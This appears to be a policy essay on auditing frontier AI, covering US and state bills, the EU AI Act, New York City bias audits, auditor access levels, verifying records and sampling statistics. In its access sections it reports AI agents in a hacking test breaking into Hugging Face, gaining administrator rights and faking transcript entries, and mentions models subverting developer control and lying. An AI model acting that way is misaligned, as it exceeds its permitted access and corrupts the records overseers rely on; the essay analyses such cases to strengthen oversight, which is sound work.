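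The auditor at this level needs relevant competence but no licence. She and the developer may hold no financial interest in each other, and her fee may not depend on the result, which addresses part of the dispute over developers paying their own auditors. She gets timely access to the records, staff and systems she reasonably needs, but the developer may forbid notes and copies and require her to read sensitive material on its premises. It is less clear what the government would see, because one clause has the developer send the Under Secretary the redacted report, while another requires an unredacted copy of anything the developer redacts before publication.

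Developers in the upper tier, called "very large", have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. Besides the compliance audit, they must retain a licensed IVO to assess on a continuing basis whether their framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon.

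The bill would let a private firm make a judgement that belongs to the public, and two competent IVOs could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results. Licensing gives the public some control. An applicant must submit a plan covering its benchmarks, methods and staff qualifications, and the Under Secretary, whom expert panels may advise, must find every element adequate before granting a licence. This is close to the market that Hadfield and Clark proposed, although an IVO could not levy fines and officials could not measure its results by a simple count, as they can with car accidents.

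An IVO must report at least every six months. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate the final wording before the government sees it. The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about any recommended corrections, and the IVO has seven more days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. The developer must send the government a response that includes this opinion within 30 days of receiving the original report. If new information shows that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, the IVO must file a supplementary report within seven days of reaching that conclusion.

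A developer can be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, refusing access, failing to respond or misleading the government in its response. Rejecting a recommendation is not a listed violation, although the Under Secretary could write regulations that make some corrections compulsory. For most problems, then, an unfavorable assessment serves as a warning to officials and, after redaction, to the public.

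For imminent catastrophic risks, however, the bill gives IVOs a screening role. An IVO that finds such a risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, first by a provisional order lasting up to 45 days and then by a final order lasting 90 days, which could be renewed on a fresh finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations could lead to prison.

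The Secretary does not have to wait for a referral, but the bill gives the department few ways to discover a danger itself. Officials would receive incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments, and could ask for the IVO's unredacted report and supporting materials. They could order another assessment to reproduce a doubtful finding, but an IVO would carry it out. The bill does not give the department's staff a right to enter a developer's offices or test its models. If the developer challenged a provisional order, the Secretary would have the burden of supporting it with evidence, much of which would probably have come from the IVO.

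A favourable assessment gives the developer no immunity and no presumption that it has obeyed the law, but the IVO does receive legal protection. Victims of a catastrophe could not sue the IVO that had assessed the model unless they had clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. Some protection may be necessary to persuade anyone to do this work, since damages from one incident could far exceed a testing firm's assets. However, this protection leaves the loss of its licence as the main penalty for a careless IVO. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if models that the IVO verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the failure, recommended adequate corrections and been ignored. An IVO might therefore recommend a correction for every weakness it can imagine, which would protect its licence but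 make its reports less useful for screening.

The July bill would also have ended the Illinois audits. It would have barred states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in third-party auditing, risk transparency and incident reporting, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the laws it targeted. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, the revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws. It still relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

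If Congress passed the revision, a developer could face both state and federal audits. Illinois lets developers comply through an equivalent federal standard, but Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the standard must require third-party audits at least as rigorous as Illinois's. A yearly compliance audit like the one in the July bill might well qualify, but the White House accord would not because it has no requirements.

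### Bills that keep the decision in government

Two other proposals from the same week would give officials a larger role. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Because the bill relies on IVOs for the evaluations, approval would rest largely on their work, and a favourable report would count for more than under the FRONTIER Act. The bill would set up supervised assurance, with the government making the final decision, but private audits could in practice replace government inspection if officials had no test results of their own and approved whatever the IVOs passed.

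The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is the only one of the three based on inspection. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also require a developer to keep its models' capabilities from growing faster than a stated rate, which no private assurer could do.

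The draft fits Khan's argument that a government team can handle five or so frontier developers, but it depends on that team being in place. Emergency powers would begin almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the draft's biggest problem. Audits under the accord are due to begin in weeks, so an official who prefers public testing might still want private auditors in the meantime, provided the law that brought them in had an end date or required a review.

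Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill, which Politico published in October 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the July version of the FRONTIER Act. More seriously, he wrote that it arguably makes it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it is today. This is a critic's reading, and it concerns the government's powers more than the quality of any audit. If he is right, the draft comes closer than the other federal proposals to removing public control, however good the private checks are.

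### What a certificate is worth in court

A law can also reward certification by limiting a developer's liability after an accident. California's SB 813, which failed, would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, to certify AI models and applications. Under the bill as introduced in 2025, a developer whose model was certified at the time of an injury would have had an affirmative defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. An affirmative defence defeats a claim even if the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

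Suppose a certified model gives a factory's control system a faulty instruction and a worker is hurt. In an ordinary negligence case, a jury would decide whether the developer took reasonable care, and could find that it had not, even after hearing about the certificate. Under SB 813 as introduced, the certificate could have ended the claim, leaving the worker to bear the loss even if the certifier had missed an obvious fault.

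SB 813 would have replaced part of the work of courts, not of inspectors, since California had none for these models. Lawsuits can reveal hidden failures because plaintiffs can demand internal documents that no regulator has asked for. If a defence ends a case early, the plaintiffs can no longer demand those documents.

Legislators can give certificates a weaker effect, such as the rebuttable presumption of compliance that O'Keefe and Frazier suggest. An even weaker option is to let a court consider the certificate as one piece of evidence. The legal effect should depend on how many real failures the certifier catches. Nobody yet knows that figure for frontier models, so the weakest effect is the safest for now. The FRONTIER Act's July text gives certificates no stronger effect than that for developers.

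Connecticut is testing the idea on a smaller scale, with a pilot of up to five IVOs. A pilot makes sense when the quality of the verifiers is unknown, but limiting their number does not by itself show how good they are. The state would learn most by having two of them examine the same system without seeing each other's results.

### Europe's mixture of self-assessment and inspection

The EU's AI Act sets separate rules for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software for ranking job applicants, scoring exams or deciding who gets credit. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider (the company that develops it and sells it under its own name) must show that the system meets requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

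For most of the listed uses, including hiring, education and credit, the provider checks its own quality-management system and technical documents, signs a declaration of conformity and registers the system, with no outside review required first.

Article 43 provides for assessment by a notified body mainly for biometric systems, such as remote face recognition or software that infers emotions. Even for these, a provider may do its own assessment if it has fully applied the official European technical standards. It needs a notified body if those standards do not exist or it has applied only part of them. Publishing a standard can therefore reduce outside checking, which is reasonable only if the standard is precise enough for a provider to judge its own work honestly. AI in an already regulated product, such as a medical device, is assessed under that product's existing procedure, which may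 require a notified body.

In the EU, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place for biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use. Legislators decided that a private certificate was not enough for such intrusive government tools.

A notified body's certificate lasts up to four years for a biometric system and five for AI in a regulated product, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. A provider that needs a certificate cannot lawfully sell the system without it. But the certificate does not bind the market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products after sale. They can obtain a provider's documents and its training and test data. They can also demand source code if they need it to judge conformity and other methods have proved insufficient. EU product law lets them inspect without notice and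 obtain samples under a false identity. They can order a company to fix, withdraw or recall a system, and Article 82 lets them require action on a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

The EU regime is the most complete version of supervised assurance among those covered here, because public authorities designate the assurers and can also inspect the products they certify. Providers of hiring and credit systems, however, assess themselves instead of using an outside assurer, and authorities may inspect later. How much protection that gives depends on how often the authorities inspect, and there is no record of this yet. As the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now begin on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and on August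 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Unlike the EU, the city requires employers to get an independent audit of their hiring software, but the audit covers far less than the EU's requirements.

The law applies to tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must have examined the tool for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also notify candidates who live in the city.

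The auditor's main task is to calculate the share of each group that the tool selects and divide it by the share for the most selected group. If a tool advances 100 of 200 men and 70 of 200 women, the rates are 50 and 35 percent, and the impact ratio for women is 0.70. The auditor repeats this for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of sex, race and ethnicity. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group scoring above the median.

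Software could do nearly all of this, given reliable data. But no ratio counts as a failure. An employer whose audit shows 0.70 may keep using the tool after publishing the figure, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The audit also does not cover age or disability, or test whether the tool predicts who will do the job well.

Few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 13 notices telling candidates about a tool and 18 audit reports, which means under 5 percent of the employers had published an audit. The rest may still have complied with the law. Some used no such tool, and others could decide that theirs fell outside the definition, for instance because a recruiter could overrule it. The city's rules count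 a tool as substantially assisting a decision only if its output is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor or overrides conclusions drawn from other factors. Since employers apply this test themselves and need not publish their reasoning, an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law.

An inspector could ask an employer what software it uses and how. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) examined how well New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and received two in about two years. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, three quarters of the calls never reached the right department. Few applicants would have had a reason to call, because people rejected by software often don't know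 that software was involved.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They did not prove that each was a violation, but a gap that large is hard to explain by differences of interpretation alone. Public bodies rarely repeat each other's checks on the same companies, and this result is evidence against assuming that government inspection is a reliable standard for judging private audits.

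Employers had little reason to worry about the penalties. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, though each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. An employer that suspected its tool would produce embarrassing ratios could reasonably conclude that staying silent would cost less than an audit.

Illinois should have less trouble than New York City finding companies that skip their audits. New York City has no list of employers that use hiring tools. Frontier developers are few and conspicuous because training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, and from January 2027 those above the revenue threshold must file a disclosure statement with Illinois. The July FRONTIER Act would also have required the Under Secretary to publish a list of registered large developers.

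## Giving the assurer access to reliable evidence

Once a regulator knows which developers need an audit, the assurer has to see enough of each company to find a violation. Her access can range from reading the company's website to entering its data centre without warning. She also needs a way to tell whether the records she receives are genuine.

### The ladder of access

Each higher level of access lets the assurer detect violations that would be hidden at lower levels. At the lowest level, the assurer reads public documents. These can show that a developer has published no safety framework or has left out a topic that the law requires. The Midas Project needed little more than such documents for its complaint about Codex.

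At the next level of access, the assurer sends queries to the deployed product, and may find that a model writes malware on request although the developer's documents say it refuses. Queries alone are enough for much discrimination testing. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the model it could see. One task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. For all but the smallest auditors, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while seeing the model's inner workings cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. An assurer doing a bias audit like New York City's therefore barely needs to see inside the software if she can query it often enough.

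The third level of access lets the assurer query the model with its safeguards off. Suppose a developer reports that its model cannot help anyone make a pathogen, and so skips the precautions that its framework requires for models that can. If a filter blocks questions about pathogens, queries to the product will seem to confirm the report. With the filter off, the assurer may get a working recipe. This matters even if the filter is good, because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without it.

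Access to the model's internals, the numbers it computes between receiving a question and giving an answer, can also help auditors detect faked answers. In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. They scored the auditors on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. Auditors that saw only the model's final yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.5, however many queries they made. Auditors that also saw the raw score and the inner layers scored about 0.19 higher on average, because these values did not fit the question asked. The models were tiny, so the gain may differ for large ones.

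Access to internals can also help an assurer detect when a model is lying. Goyal and colleagues built lie detectors for four large language models. A detector trained on 100 conversations with access to one inner layer scored 0.92, while one trained on 3,000 conversations without access to inner layers scored 0.90. Access to more layers added almost nothing on average, so a developer that will not hand over a whole model might offer one layer as a compromise. But even with the most data and full access, the detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and only 0.67 on new kinds, so a detector finding no lies is weak evidence that a model is honest.

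Training and deployment records, the fifth rung, can reveal violations involving a model the developer never sells. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), so nobody querying OpenAI's public products could have found the problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the incident to argue that outsiders must work inside developers, with employee-level access, instead of testing the final version shortly before release. Apollo wants that role for itself, but the argument holds for any risk that arises before release.

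Staff interviews can show that the records describe a procedure nobody follows. The minutes may record that a safety committee approved every release, while its members say they usually saw the test results after the launch. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) similarly argues that without interviews, walkthroughs and incident records, a company's own auditors can assess what a policy is meant to do but cannot test whether it works.

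The highest level of access is the unannounced visit. A developer might run a model without safeguards on machines missing from its inventory, and its managers might tell staff not to mention them. With a week's notice, the developer could switch the machines off before the assurer arrived.

An assurer with a high level of access still needs the evidence available at lower levels. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that outside researchers and users often see behaviour that does not appear in controlled tests, so even an assurer with full access to the weights should read customers' complaints.

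### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and methods into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs below are their own loose estimates.

| Level | Time | Main access | Example of a claim it supports | What may still escape | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
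| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; samples of logs; safety documents; interviews | The company's tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant staff; continuous monitoring | The company made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Compromised monitoring tools or hardware; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
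| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independently chosen teams; hardware checks; short-notice visits | The company kept to agreed limits on fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion methods unknown to the designers | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues placed the best current practice at AAL-1. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026. They also thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

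Two projects have since gone beyond AAL-1 and part of the way to AAL-2. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including unedited reasoning, and to private information about how they monitor AI used inside the company. Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI studying training, evaluations and internal use. However, METR looked only at whether AI agents could start running without the company's knowledge, and Apollo will look only at whether models try to subvert their developers' control. An AAL-2 audit would also cover matters such as misuse and the theft of model weights.

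At AAL-1 and AAL-2, the assurer can catch carelessness, but she assumes that the company is not actively deceiving her. Inspectors have powers of entry and search largely because some companies do deceive. An AAL-2 audit could therefore replace much routine checking, but it would be a poor substitute for inspecting a company that the regulator suspects of fraud.

### Knowing that the records are genuine

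A file can look complete and still contain fabricated evidence, as has been alleged at Delve, a company that sells automated compliance. The simplest protection is for the assurer to draw records directly from the system that produced them. With a read-only account on a developer's deployment system, for example, she can copy the log herself instead of accepting a spreadsheet from which an employee may have deleted rows.

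If she cannot get such an account, she can compare records that were created separately. METR did this after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' work, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR pointed out that the set might be incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196, selected by a simpler and broader search. METR then took 100 random messages from a separate record, a copy of the agents' message board, and looked for the transcript in which each had been written. From the matches, it concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

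METR also found that AI agents, as well as developers, can forge evidence. Agents had faked entries in more than 7 percent of the transcripts, all apparently as small experiments. OpenAI's copy of the message board dated from July 20, after agents had gained administrator rights over the machines that ran it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the board but could not rule it out. A developer should therefore keep its logs where the AI systems being logged cannot access them.

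Tamper-evident logs make later changes detectable. In a common design, each entry includes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the entry before it. Altering an old entry changes its hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. If the assurer holds a recent hash, the developer also cannot rewrite the whole chain without detection. But such a log preserves whatever someone submitted, whether or not it was true. *Who Audits the Auditor?* (2026) acknowledges that its own system, which records fraud checks on a blockchain, would preserve a prediction that was false from the start. Tamper-evident logs also cannot reveal an event that nobody logged.

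### Matching the tested model to the deployed one

A developer could give the assurer a cautious model and sell its customers a cheaper or less restricted one. At AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues propose that assurers develop a statistical signature of the tested model's behaviour and compare it with the product. This takes few resources and should catch a crude substitution, but it cannot prove that the two models are the same, because different models may behave alike on every question the assurer asks.

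Secure hardware offers stronger proof. Some chips have a sealed area that the machine's owner cannot read or alter, and can issue a signed statement, called an attestation, identifying the software running there. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes an audit in which the developer and the assurer first check the attestation. The developer then sends the encrypted model to the sealed area, and the assurer sends the encrypted tests. The chip runs the tests and releases a single overall result, so neither party sees the other's secrets. Later, a customer can check that the product runs on the model that was tested.

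This design suits a fixed test better than an investigation, since an assurer who sees only an overall score cannot follow up on a strange answer. The published protocol can also test a compressed copy of the model, but the result is then approximate. Everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Frontier developers are still at an early stage with the technique. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tried secure hardware for evaluations in which both sides keep their secrets, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

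Zero-knowledge proofs are an alternative that does not depend on special chips. They let one party prove that a computation was correct without revealing what went into it. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) gives the example of a bank that must show an auditor that its credit scores come from an approved model. The bank registers fingerprints of the model and the approved input data, then supplies a proof that the registered model produced the scores from those data. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the model, but the proof does not show whether the model is fair or whether the bank uses it for applicants outside the approved data.

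Cryptographic proofs of inference have been too slow to use on large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that they take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. At 300 seconds each, proving 10,000 test replies one after another would take about five weeks. The paper's method takes milliseconds. The developer commits to a record of the whole computation, and the verifier checks a few randomly chosen paths through it from output to input. This gives a weaker guarantee, because the verifier never checks most of the computation.

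A developer can change what a model does without touching its weights, by altering its standing instructions, filters or tools. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. Even a perfect proof that the weights match does not rule it out, so the assurer should record the settings as well as the model, and the developer should have to report changes to either.

### Access by contract and access by law

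Most outside access to frontier developers still depends on the developer's consent. OpenAI invited three researchers, two from METR and one working under contract, to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and they spent six days on its premises. OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and could redact any non-public information. Goyal and colleagues add that the researchers could not query the main model involved, and that SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report the incident because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The investigation was still valuable. OpenAI shared more than a thousand transcripts without being obliged to, and METR praised its openness. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

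The Decoder reports that METR's list of what a fuller investigation would need includes running every model involved, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar incidents. OpenAI's newer arrangements are broader than the Hugging Face investigation but still limited. In November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but points out that they fall short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

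Dependence on consent can also affect what an assurer writes. In its four-company pilot, METR let any participant withdraw silently before approving the use of its information. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that needing good working relationships influenced the pilot's design and some of its judgements, including how hard it resisted redactions. An inspector with legal powers has less reason to make such concessions.

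Public bodies can also be refused access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute, like a private assurer, can test a model only if the developer agrees. The European Commission, by contrast, can demand access to a general-purpose model under the AI Act and fine a developer that refuses.

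Suppose again that a developer repeats a failed safety test until its model passes on the ninth attempt. The assurer asks for the first eight results, and the developer replies that they would reveal how it trains its models. She can offer to read them on its premises or, if her contract allows, take the dispute to a mediator. If the developer still refuses, none of her remaining options will get her the results. She can qualify her opinion, disclaim one or resign. Brundage and colleagues would also let her draw an adverse inference, meaning that she counts an unjustified refusal as evidence against the company. That would make withholding less attractive, but a developer with a good reason to refuse needs a fair hearing first, for which they propose arbitration.

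A statute can give an assurer some of an inspector's powers, as the access duties in Illinois and the July FRONTIER Act do. But even at the bill's maximum fine of $1 million a day, a developer that refused an IVO access for two weeks would owe $14 million, which might cost it less than a delayed launch or proof of a violation. A law could instead treat the audit as failed until the developer provides the evidence. It could also require the assurer to report a refusal within days, so that the regulator can demand the records and pass them to the assurer. The regulator can do this only if it has its own power to demand records, which is a reason to keep inspection powers even where assurers do nearly all the checking. Finally, the law should stop a developer from dismissing an assurer during an audit without telling the regulator. Otherwise, a company could end an audit because it expected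 a bad result.

### Secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving access. Anyone who copies the weights of a dangerous model can use it without its safeguards, and even ordinary queries can help a rival imitate a model or extract some of its training data. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI also worry that evaluators working in their offices could carry secrets to competitors.

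Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, prospective buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems. Developers can use the same safeguards. An assurer can work in a "clean room", an isolated environment she cannot take files out of, on a device that the company monitors. The company can show each member of her team only part of the material, and a contract can make them liable for leaks. For code too sensitive to show to anyone outside the company, *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) proposes that an AI model trusted by both sides read the code and report whether it breaks agreed rules. The model can make mistakes, so this provides only what the paper calls a soft guarantee.

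Some safeguards would damage the audit. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would have the developer's employees watch evaluators as they work. Brundage and colleagues want tests hidden from the developer, because a developer that sees the questions can train its next model to pass them. Employees could reasonably supervise the handling of model weights but stay out of the room while the assurer chooses and runs her tests. Another proposal would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would reduce leaks, but there are so few qualified assurers that it could leave some developers without one.

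The harder conflict is over publication, because the facts that reveal a danger may also be trade secrets. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. Yet both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' sources. More than 100 signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) ask for evaluators to have full editorial control.

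The Hugging Face report shows a workable compromise on what to publish. METR gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR also opened the public version with a statement on whether OpenAI had made any redactions that were important to METR's conclusions and not explained in the text. A regulator can receive the full report under a legal duty of confidentiality and judge for itself whether each redaction protects a secret or hides a violation, so it should not have to rely on such a statement.

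## How many samples it takes to find a rare failure

Even an assurer with full access to a model can test only a sample of what people will ask it to do, and the failures that worry a regulator most may be too rare to appear in that sample. If she finds none, the model may be safe, or she may have tested too few cases. How much confidence her result justifies depends on how many cases she tested, how she chose them and how similar they were to one another.

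### The chance of seeing a failure

Suppose a model fails in a share p of its uses, and the assurer tests n uses, picking each at random and independently of the rest. Any one test has a probability of 1 − p of showing no failure, so all n of them show none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Her chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95 percent chance, she needs (1 − p)ⁿ to be 0.05 or less, so n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). If the model fails once in 1,000 uses, she needs 2,995 tests. If it fails once in a million, she needs about 3 million. For small rates she can divide 3 by the rate, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p.

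| Failure rate | Tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure | Failures at 100 million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 100,000 a day |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 1,000 a day |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | 100 a day |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion | 1 every ten days |

A system that fails once in a million uses would show no failures in most tests, but with 100 million uses a day it would fail about 100 times daily. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT, which at the same rate would mean more than 2,500 failures a day.

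Whether an assurer can afford 3 million tests depends on what she is testing. If each test is a short reply that costs one cent to generate and grade, the tests would cost $30,000, or 5 to 10 percent of the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate for their most basic audit. If each test is a long task for an AI agent and costs $5, the total would be $15 million.

No testing budget is large enough to show by random testing alone that catastrophes are rare enough. For a system used 100 million times a day, an assurer would need more than a trillion random tests without a failure to show that it will cause less than one disaster in ten years. Regulators have to judge these risks on other evidence, such as whether the model has the dangerous ability at all and how well its safeguards withstand attack.

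### What a clean sample proves

When the assurer finds no failures, she can reverse the calculation to get an upper limit on the failure rate. Under what statisticians call the rule of three, after n independent tests without a failure, she can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. If the rate were higher, the chance of a clean result would have been less than 5 percent. With 3,000 clean tests, she can reject rates above 1 in 1,000. But the true rate could easily be 1 in 2,000, which would mean 50,000 failures a day in a system used 100 million times a day.

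Developers and researchers often report that they found zero failures without giving the upper limit on the failure rate. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) cite two examples. In its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives a share of 0.0 percent and states that the model made no attempt to get around an automatic review. The other example is a study that found no instance of one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the rate in that study could be as high as 1 in 930.

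*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) sets a better example. It tested language models on many versions of school arithmetic problems, and when a model made no errors in a million evaluations, it reported an error rate between zero and 5.3 in a million. The upper limit is higher than 3 in a million because the paper used a stricter confidence level, 99 percent. An official comparing two assurers' limits should therefore check that both used the same confidence level.

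The 95 percent figure means that a model that breaks the limit would pass the test no more than 5 percent of the time. It is not the chance that a model that passes meets the limit, so an official who already has strong reasons to think a model is unsafe, such as a run of complaints, should still have doubts after a clean sample.

The guarantee also no longer holds if somebody can repeat the test and keep the best result. In the earlier example, a developer's model passed a safety test on the ninth attempt. If that model fails once in 1,000 uses and each attempt consists of 2,995 fresh tests, one attempt has a 5 percent chance of producing no failures, but nine attempts have a 37 percent chance of producing at least one clean result. An assurer therefore needs to know about every run. She can plan in advance to tolerate one failure without starting again, but she will then need about 4,740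 tests instead of 2,995 to support the same limit.

A clean sample also does not rule out failures that the grader cannot recognise, or failures in a model whose settings have changed since the test. It gives little assurance against attackers, who choose their own prompts and can try again. By the same formula, an attacker whose prompt succeeds once in 1,000 tries has a 95 percent chance of success within 2,995 tries.

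In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) repeatedly put 313 harmful questions to five small open models, without tricks to get past the safety training. With one reply per question, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the questions. With 10,000 replies per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent. A regulator concerned about misuse should therefore ask how often a persistent attacker succeeds, as well as how often ordinary use goes wrong.

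### Samples of records

Checking a company's procedures usually means sampling from a fixed set of records, so finding a failure takes fewer samples than it would with an unlimited set at the same failure rate. Suppose a developer made 1,000 changes to a deployed system last year, and 10 of the change records lack the required approval. If an assurer checks 60 records at random, her chance of missing all ten is the number of ways to choose 60 records from the 990 approved ones, divided by the number of ways to choose 60 from all 1,000. That is about 0.54, so she will find at least one of the ten about 46 percent of the time.

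So an auditor who checks 60 records would more often than not find no exceptions at a company that skipped approval for 1 percent of its changes. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, she needs to check about 258 of the 1,000 records. If only one record lacked approval, she would need to check 950.

Records are finite, unlike possible prompts, so a program can compare all 1,000 changes with the approval system and leave no sampling error. The assurer can then spend her time on a sample of what the program cannot check, such as whether the person who approved a change had read the test results. She should also check everything when the set is small. If a developer released 12 models in a year and broke its own rules for one of them, a sample of three releases has only a 25 percent chance of including that one.

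The assurer also needs a separate test of whether the list of changes is complete, like METR's comparison of OpenAI's transcripts with the agents' message board.

### Prompts that repeat one another

Automated testing can easily produce a very large sample that contains little information. An assurer might write 100 request templates with blanks for a name, a place or a chemical, and have software fill them in to make 10,000 prompts. If the model handles one prompt from a template safely, it will probably handle the others safely too, so each extra prompt from that template provides less information than an unrelated prompt would.

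Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, the number of independent tests that would be about as informative. If each template produces m prompts, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two prompts from the same template, the assurer divides her number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

If an auditor runs 100 prompts per template and results within a template have a correlation of 0.2, she divides the total number of prompts by 20.8 to account for the overlap. Her 10,000 prompts then give about as much information as 480 independent ones. If none of them produces a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 1 in 160. Ignoring the correlation would give a limit of 1 in 3,300, which is too low.

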